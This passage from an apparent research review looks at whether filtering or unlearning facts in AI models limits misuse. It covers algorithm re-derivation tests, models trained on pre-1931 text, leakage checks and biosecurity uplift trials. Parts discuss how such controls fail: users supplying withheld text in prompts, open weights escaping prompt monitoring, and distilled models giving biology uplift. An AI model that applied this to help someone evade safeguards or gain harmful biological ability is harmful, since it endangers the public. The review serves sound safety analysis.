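| Kadane | Find the stretch of a list with the largest sum | 98.4% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| Dijkstra | Find the shortest route through a network | 88.3% | 95.3% | 100.0% |
| Euclid | Find the largest number that divides two others | 37.5% | 40.6% | 67.2% |
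| Moore | Find the majority choice in a single pass | 0.0% | 3.1% | 87.5% |
| Strassen | Multiply tables of numbers with fewer multiplications | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

Algorithms that follow from a simple idea were usually easier to recover. Moore's algorithm is an exception. It is only a few lines long, but it depends on the unexpected idea of letting different votes cancel out. With step-by-step hints, the models could write most of the programs, so they mainly lacked the ideas rather than the programming skill.

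Feedback helped the models keep trying but did not give them new ideas. Without feedback, they wrote less after each failure and sometimes gave up. With feedback from a stronger model, one Qwen model's average success rate rose from 20.5% to 36.6%, but the share of algorithms it recovered stayed at 50%.

In a separate test, Zhao, Luo and colleagues left the models' knowledge intact and only prevented them from writing the algorithm's name. Average success across four reasoning models fell by 23 percentage points. The models apparently used the name to help them remember the method, so their ordinary success on such problems depends a good deal on recall.

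The researchers treat the recovery rates as an approximate upper limit on what the models could invent, because unlearning may leave some of the knowledge behind. But unlearning also lowered Gemma's average score on competition maths from 82% to 68%, so some failures may reflect weaker reasoning in general. The models were also small, and much larger ones might do better.

### Models trained only on old text

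A more direct way to withhold later discoveries is to train a model from scratch on text that predates them. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known test of this kind. In *Fireside Chat* (2026), a transcript from the Indian Institute of Science, he suggests training a system on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it can come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He regards this as a test of full human-level intelligence and said in February 2026 that it was still a few years away.

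Much of what Einstein needed was already known by then. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) lists his starting points, including the constant speed of light, how objects fall, and a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not explain. The hard part is finding the theory that connects them.

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that current language models cannot propose the premises of a new theory, as Einstein did for relativity. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a known rule to a case, induction finds a rule from many examples, and abduction proposes a new explanation for an observation. Einstein had too few observations for induction, and he could not deduce his premises because deduction has to start from them. A model might prove the consequences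 of relativity if someone supplied the premises, but Zahavy believes it could not propose them. The argument is based on one historical case rather than on experiments.

The first attempts with historical models have mostly failed. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article that draws on a report in *Nature*, describes Michael Hla's project Machina Mirabilis. The project produced GPT-1900, a model trained on text from before 1900. Hla gave it descriptions of experiments that led to modern physics, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. More often, it imitated the language of old physics books without working out how the observations fitted together.

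Hla also gave the model the thought experiment about a person in a lift that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. The model therefore had part of the idea it was supposed to find, but still failed to develop the theory.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, tested models trained on English text from before 1931. The largest, talkie, has 13 billion parameters. They showed the models a few short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones, allowing up to 100 tries at each problem. The models did far worse than models trained on the web, but their performance improved slowly as they got larger.

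All the correct programs were single lines or small changes to an example. In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understood inverse functions. This is a small inference from text in the prompt, much easier than inventing the computer.

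They also suggest asking such models to come up with later inventions, including the helicopter and the photocopying process, but give no results. The Ranke models, a similar project, have 4 billion parameters, 80 billion tokens of training text and cut-off dates from 1913 to 1946, according to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026). Nobody seems to have published a test of whether they can come up with later discoveries.

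These failures are weak evidence about what stronger models could infer. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) compared several historical models on easy school science questions in *A Language Model from 1913*. Talkie got 56% right, while a modern Qwen model with less than a third as many parameters got 77%. Old text is scarce, and scanning software garbles much of it. In one experiment by Levine and colleagues, such scans were only 30% as useful for training as copies typed by people.

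Modern models are more capable, but they have already read about the discoveries, which can raise their scores. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), an open model with 20 billion parameters had to decide which of two rival explanations was a reinterpretation of existing theory, such as Einstein's or his predecessor Lorentz's. Across three historical cases and two invented ones, it was right 87% of the time when it saw the real names, but only 48% of the time, about the same as guessing, when the researchers replaced them. It still got relativity right every time because it could recognise the famous formula.

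### Checking for later text

If a model trained on text up to 1911 did produce general relativity, researchers would first have to rule out that the theory was in its training data. Old books often contain later introductions and footnotes, and libraries misdate some books. Levine and colleagues also found that modern scanning systems sometimes insert modern facts into old pages.

Ranke's developers leave out documents with doubtful dates. One of them, Göttlich, explained in an online exchange (vintermann and DGoettlich, 2025) that if a document has several possible dates, they use the latest. During training, they also check that the model is learning facts from before the cut-off but not after it. For talkie, Levine and colleagues built a classifier to remove documents containing phrases that did not fit the period.

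Some later text still got into the training data. An early version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his laws. The 13-billion-parameter version knew about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. The standard GPT-1900 model also includes some data from after 1900, according to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the page for a stricter version. Zhang does not specify which version of GPT-1900 gave the answer about pulses of light.

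One common check measures how surprising a model finds descriptions of events:

surprise = −log₂ P(description) / length of the description in bytes.

Events after a model's cut-off should be more surprising to it than earlier ones. This is true of Talkie, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s. Luo and colleagues found the same pattern in other historical models and, as expected, not in a modern Llama model. However, *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese, reports that surprise at events after 1840 also rose in models of old text without that cut-off, including one trained on data that included the test text. A rise can therefore come from changes in language or subject matter.

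Luo and colleagues also asked the models directly about 1,744 events. An answer counted as fully correct if it gave the right year and added accurate information. A looser score did not require the right year.

| Model | Cut-off | Earlier events, fully correct | Later events, fully correct | Later events, looser score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 34.5% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
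| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The low scores on later events suggest, but don't prove, that the data was clean. GPT-1900 recalled few events even from its own period, so it might also fail to recall later events that were in its training data. Talkie gave no fully correct answers about later events, though its developers had already found that it had learned about some of them.

Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in their model, TypewriterLM, to publications that began before 1913 and continued for decades. The library catalogue gave only the starting year, so the filter kept the later volumes as well. The model learned from these volumes about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964.

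Later training can also introduce modern knowledge. Levine and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude models to judge talkie's answers and take part in practice conversations, which they acknowledge influenced talkie's behaviour. Luo and colleagues instead limited the practice answers to words from a passage written before 1913, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this".

### What proof can reach and experiment must supply

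The most capable models of 2026 have gone well beyond re-deriving old mathematics. In May, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Zhang cites the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan, who calls the result a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced some small new abstractions. He adds that the AI combined ideas from the existing mathematical literature.

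A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, came out in November. Humphries (2026) notes in *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* that the proof-checking program Lean can verify the proof, though human experts do not yet understand it.

Neither result could have come from memory, because nobody had found it before. So a developer who removed a known theorem from such a model's training data could not assume the model would be unable to prove it. The small models that failed to reinvent Strassen's algorithm are a poor guide to what these larger systems can derive.

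Mathematics is especially suited to this because a proof needs no information beyond its premises. A model can try thousands of arguments, and a program like Lean can reject the faulty ones without any observations. In the terms used above, the limit on accuracy is 1, and more computing power helps the model approach it.

Reasoning alone cannot establish the result of an experiment. General relativity implies that starlight bends as it passes the Sun, while a calculation from Newton's theory gives half as much bending. Both calculations can be free of mistakes, so astronomers had to photograph stars during an eclipse to find out which one describes nature. A model without the photographs could have good reasons to prefer one theory, but it would still be making a prediction. It can use a measurement supplied in the prompt, but it cannot produce one by thinking for longer.

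Even when observations imply a general law, a model may not find it. In July 2026, Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model data from several simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. Zhang reports that the model learned a different incorrect law for each system.

No public study seems to have tested whether a model can work out hazardous knowledge that a developer filtered out of its training data. That possibility motivated *Connecting the Dots*, but its experiments used only cities, coins and simple mathematics. The closest evidence comes from O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models scored about as well as random guessing on one of their tests of biology knowledge. The models had evidently not worked out the missing knowledge from the remaining text. But they were small, and the researchers were testing their existing knowledge rather than their ability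 to infer missing facts.

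## Would a model with few facts and good reasoning be harder to misuse?

The effect of withholding facts depends partly on who is asking, because a model that can't work out a missing fact can still use it once someone supplies it. A novice who doesn't know what to look for would probably get less help from a model with few facts, while a trained scientist who can find and read the relevant papers would lose much less. The evidence for this is indirect, because no published study seems to have compared what people can do with a knowledgeable model and with one that reasons equally well but lacks the facts.

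### What does a would-be misuser lack?

The case for withholding facts is that refusal training and classifiers that block dangerous answers both leave the knowledge in the model's weights. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* argues that controlling what a model knows would give stronger protection. ("Dual-use" knowledge can serve both good and harmful purposes.) The argument is strongest for open-weight models.

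Withholding facts should also hinder novices more than experts, who already know which papers to read. A novice may not know that those papers exist, and a model that never learned the subject is less able to suggest them.

A user could give the model the missing text, but if the model runs on a company's servers, that might attract attention. In an online discussion of the work by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues on removable knowledge modules, a reader asked whether withholding knowledge is still useful if a model can derive it again or read it in the prompt. The reply was that a company could monitor prompts and intervene when someone supplies large amounts of virology text. Reading millions of tokens also takes computing power that a model with the knowledge in its weights would not need. The monitoring argument does not apply to open-weight models.

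Others think help with reasoning is harder to find than facts. Much scientific knowledge is available through a search engine. People more often lack the ability to understand a paper, choose between methods and work out why an experiment failed. Harvard's Belfer Center lists reasoning through protocols and troubleshooting among the ways models lower barriers for inexperienced people. Karpathy's cognitive core would be designed to do this kind of work well. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models already answered questions well when the prompt included the missing information.

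A small model is also easy to copy and cheap to run. SiliconANGLE's *Google's new Gemma 4 models bring complex reasoning skills to low-power devices* (2026) describes open-weight models that can run on workstations and smartphones. A model that stores fewer facts could need even less hardware. It could also work with other software. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, warns that a general model combined with specialised biological tools may have abilities that tests of either alone would miss.

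The most direct evidence for the importance of reasoning comes from distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Anthropic reports in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that a model distilled from a leading one can help people achieve dangerous capabilities in biology, even when the copied exchanges contain little biology. Better general reasoning apparently carries over to subjects that the exchanges barely mention. But Anthropic gives no figures, and the distilled model may already have known plenty of biology from its own pretraining. The finding suggests that reasoning makes stored facts more useful, but it doesn't show that a model can be dangerous without them.

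### What limits novices

Researchers call the extra ability that people gain from AI "uplift". *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a physical laboratory. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. Nobody taught them the techniques. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models of mid-2025 without the usual safety classifiers.

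Access to the models did not help more people finish the core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed it, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%), though the difference could be due to chance. The AI group also got further through the work. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group reached that step. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

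The models seem to have helped people more with starting than with finishing. They gave usable instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong materials for a task that required more specialised analysis. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because some techniques are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

The trial can't rule out a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were lower, which left too little data to detect a smaller difference. They also provided a fully equipped laboratory and divided the work into separate tasks, so it is hard to say what someone could achieve alone. Newer models might help more than those tested.

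Studies of work done entirely on a computer have found a larger effect. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, across eight sets of biosecurity-relevant tasks. The study had 57 novices, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies. Several earlier studies in that comparison found no significant uplift, but they were small, with 30 participants in one and eight in another.

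The comparison groups in both large studies could search the internet, so everyone had access to many of the relevant facts. The gain on the computer tasks must have come from something that search did not provide, perhaps the models' reasoning or the convenience of having the right facts selected and explained. Neither study can separate these two explanations, because all the models had extensive knowledge of biology. In the laboratory, a lack of practical skill seems to have limited both groups.

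### How hard is practical skill to acquire?

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentorship, which reading the whole internet can't replace. If so, a lack of practical skill would stop most novices, whatever information their model could give them.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, disputed this in October 2026. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that "tacit knowledge" covers skills that vary widely in difficulty. They estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but need weeks to months to learn to follow a whole procedure reliably and years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They think the simplest forms of misuse would need only the basic skills, so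 inexperience is a weak protection. As evidence that these skills are accessible, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science awarded in the United States in 2022, along with student competitions and amateur laboratories.

The trial by Hong and colleagues partly supports each side. More than half of the participants who had only the internet taught themselves to grow cells, which fits SecureBio's view of basic skills. But hardly anyone completed the full sequence in eight weeks. The result also depends on that time limit, since a determined person could take longer.

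If practical skill is a weak barrier, as Jia and colleagues argue, then other barriers matter more, including access to information, which is a reason to withhold facts. However, they also point out that training materials for basic laboratory work are widely available. Removing those materials from a model's training data would achieve little, so withholding could help only with information that is hard to find elsewhere.

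AI may also take over some of the practical work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that leading models matched or beat human experts on multi-step biological tasks that required software tools. OpenAI's o4-mini also wrote and ran a procedure that a laboratory robot carried out successfully. Its low SimpleQA score suggests that it didn't need to remember many obscure facts to do this, though that test is a poor measure of how much biology a model knows.

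### What trained scientists used Claude for

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and recognise bad answers. Anthropic's misuse report describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for biological research that could also have harmful applications. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

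The models' help varied widely. In one case, Anthropic's safeguards had limited the researcher to its weakest models, and the company judged that these gave mainly clerical help with analysing data and planning studies. In another, the much stronger Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design.

These scientists were already trained, and at least some had access to laboratories. They seem to have used Claude mostly to save time on analysis, planning and writing. A model with few facts could probably do much of this work if the scientists gave it the relevant papers, so withholding facts might not hinder them much.

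But stored facts may still have mattered in these cases. The researcher who used the weaker models also drew on Claude's knowledge of the scientific literature, and Opus 5 may have needed similar knowledge to draft a grant application so quickly. Nobody tested how well the scientists would have managed with a less knowledgeable model. Anthropic also selected the most notable cases, and it can't observe people who use other companies' models or run models on their own computers. The report therefore provides little evidence about novices, for whom missing facts should matter most.

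*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. The experts' main concern was that AI lowers the barrier for less-skilled people and states. The laboratory trial gives this expert opinion only weak support so far.

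If a model gets its facts from documents, its safety depends more on how it responds to what it reads. Researchers therefore also test whether models refuse harmful aims they have to infer, as in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026).

### What developers say they leave out

Data filtering is common in commercial models, according to Maiwald and colleagues, but developers rarely publish much about it. OpenAI has given one of the few figures. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the company filtered the pretraining data for its gpt-oss models with the weapons-related content filters it had built for GPT-4o, and cut several biology datasets by about half. The description does not give the total amount removed or compare the models with unfiltered versions.

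The gpt-oss models are probably the closest public example of a filtered model that reasons well and knows few obscure facts. Yet the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports "notable strength" on written questions about biology and related harms when testers tried to bring out the larger model's full ability. The model remained below OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability. Without an unfiltered version for comparison, we can't tell whether the filter had little effect or the model would have done much better without it.

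OpenAI also found that two other open models of the time, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, had similar abilities in this area. So even a very effective filter has limited value if people can download an equally capable model elsewhere.

Google DeepMind offers its open-weight Gemma 4 models in five sizes and describes them as suited to reasoning and coding. The chipmaker NVIDIA's web page for the largest model states only that the training data was filtered for child sexual abuse material, sensitive data, quality and safety. It gives no amounts and does not define "safety", so readers can't tell whether the filter covered biology.

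The makers of biological models have been more specific about what they exclude. Maiwald and colleagues report that the training data for Evo 2, a genome model, omits viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, omits many viral proteins. Its developers published a test in which this filtering made the model's predictions about mutations much worse for viral proteins and only slightly worse for others.

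Developers can have good reasons for some secrecy. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to release their filtered training data, as a precaution. But a developer could publish how much it removed and the results of tests before and after filtering without releasing the data.

### The cost to legitimate users

Filtering also withholds knowledge from the doctors, vaccine researchers and security specialists who need it. This can be worse than a refusal, since Rathi and Radford's filtered models sometimes confidently gave false answers to health questions.

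In the protein models of Maiwald and colleagues, filtering left predictions about non-viral proteins almost unchanged, so most biologists would lose little. The models' ability to predict hidden parts of a protein fell most for viruses that infect people but are not among the pathogens of greatest concern. Vaccine researchers would therefore lose help with viruses for which the safety benefit was probably small.

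Screening requests individually can be more precise than filtering, but it has a similar problem. One scientist in Anthropic's report was studying natural toxins, with the stated aim of developing painkillers and other medicines. The company's classifier let most of the work through. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't both allow the benefits and prevent the harm in such cases, because it can't reliably identify the user's intent.

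### Could trusted users have access to the missing facts?

The models of Zhao and colleagues provide a technical basis for the trusted-user database that O'Brien and colleagues suggested, but Zhao's team did not test different levels of access.

Companies already restrict access to knowledge that a model has, which is simpler than withholding facts from its training data. Anthropic blocks a wide range of biological questions on recent models such as Claude Fable 5, and argues that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. These restrictions work only while the model's weights stay private.

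The removable modules of Roland and colleagues come closer to giving trusted users access to missing knowledge, since a developer can switch each subject on or off for different users. In a model with 800 million parameters, the modules removed a subject nearly as well as filtering did. Each sensitive subject made up only about 0.25% of that model's training text.

Roland and colleagues also compared the modules with a simpler design, which starts with a filtered model and trains a small set of additional weights for each subject. The simpler design worked about as well when only one subject was switched on. With all four on, it got worse at every subject, while the modules kept their performance. This could matter to a hospital or university whose staff need several restricted subjects at once.

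The modules are still a research prototype. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not used them in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

Putting facts in a private database or a removable module doesn't protect them if they are freely available elsewhere, because a model that reads well can use a public dataset as easily as a private one. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND to restrict the biological datasets most open to misuse, while giving legitimate scientists access. That would limit what people could supply to a model as well as what developers could train it on. But much biological data is open because sharing it helps researchers find treatments, and restricting it could slow that work.
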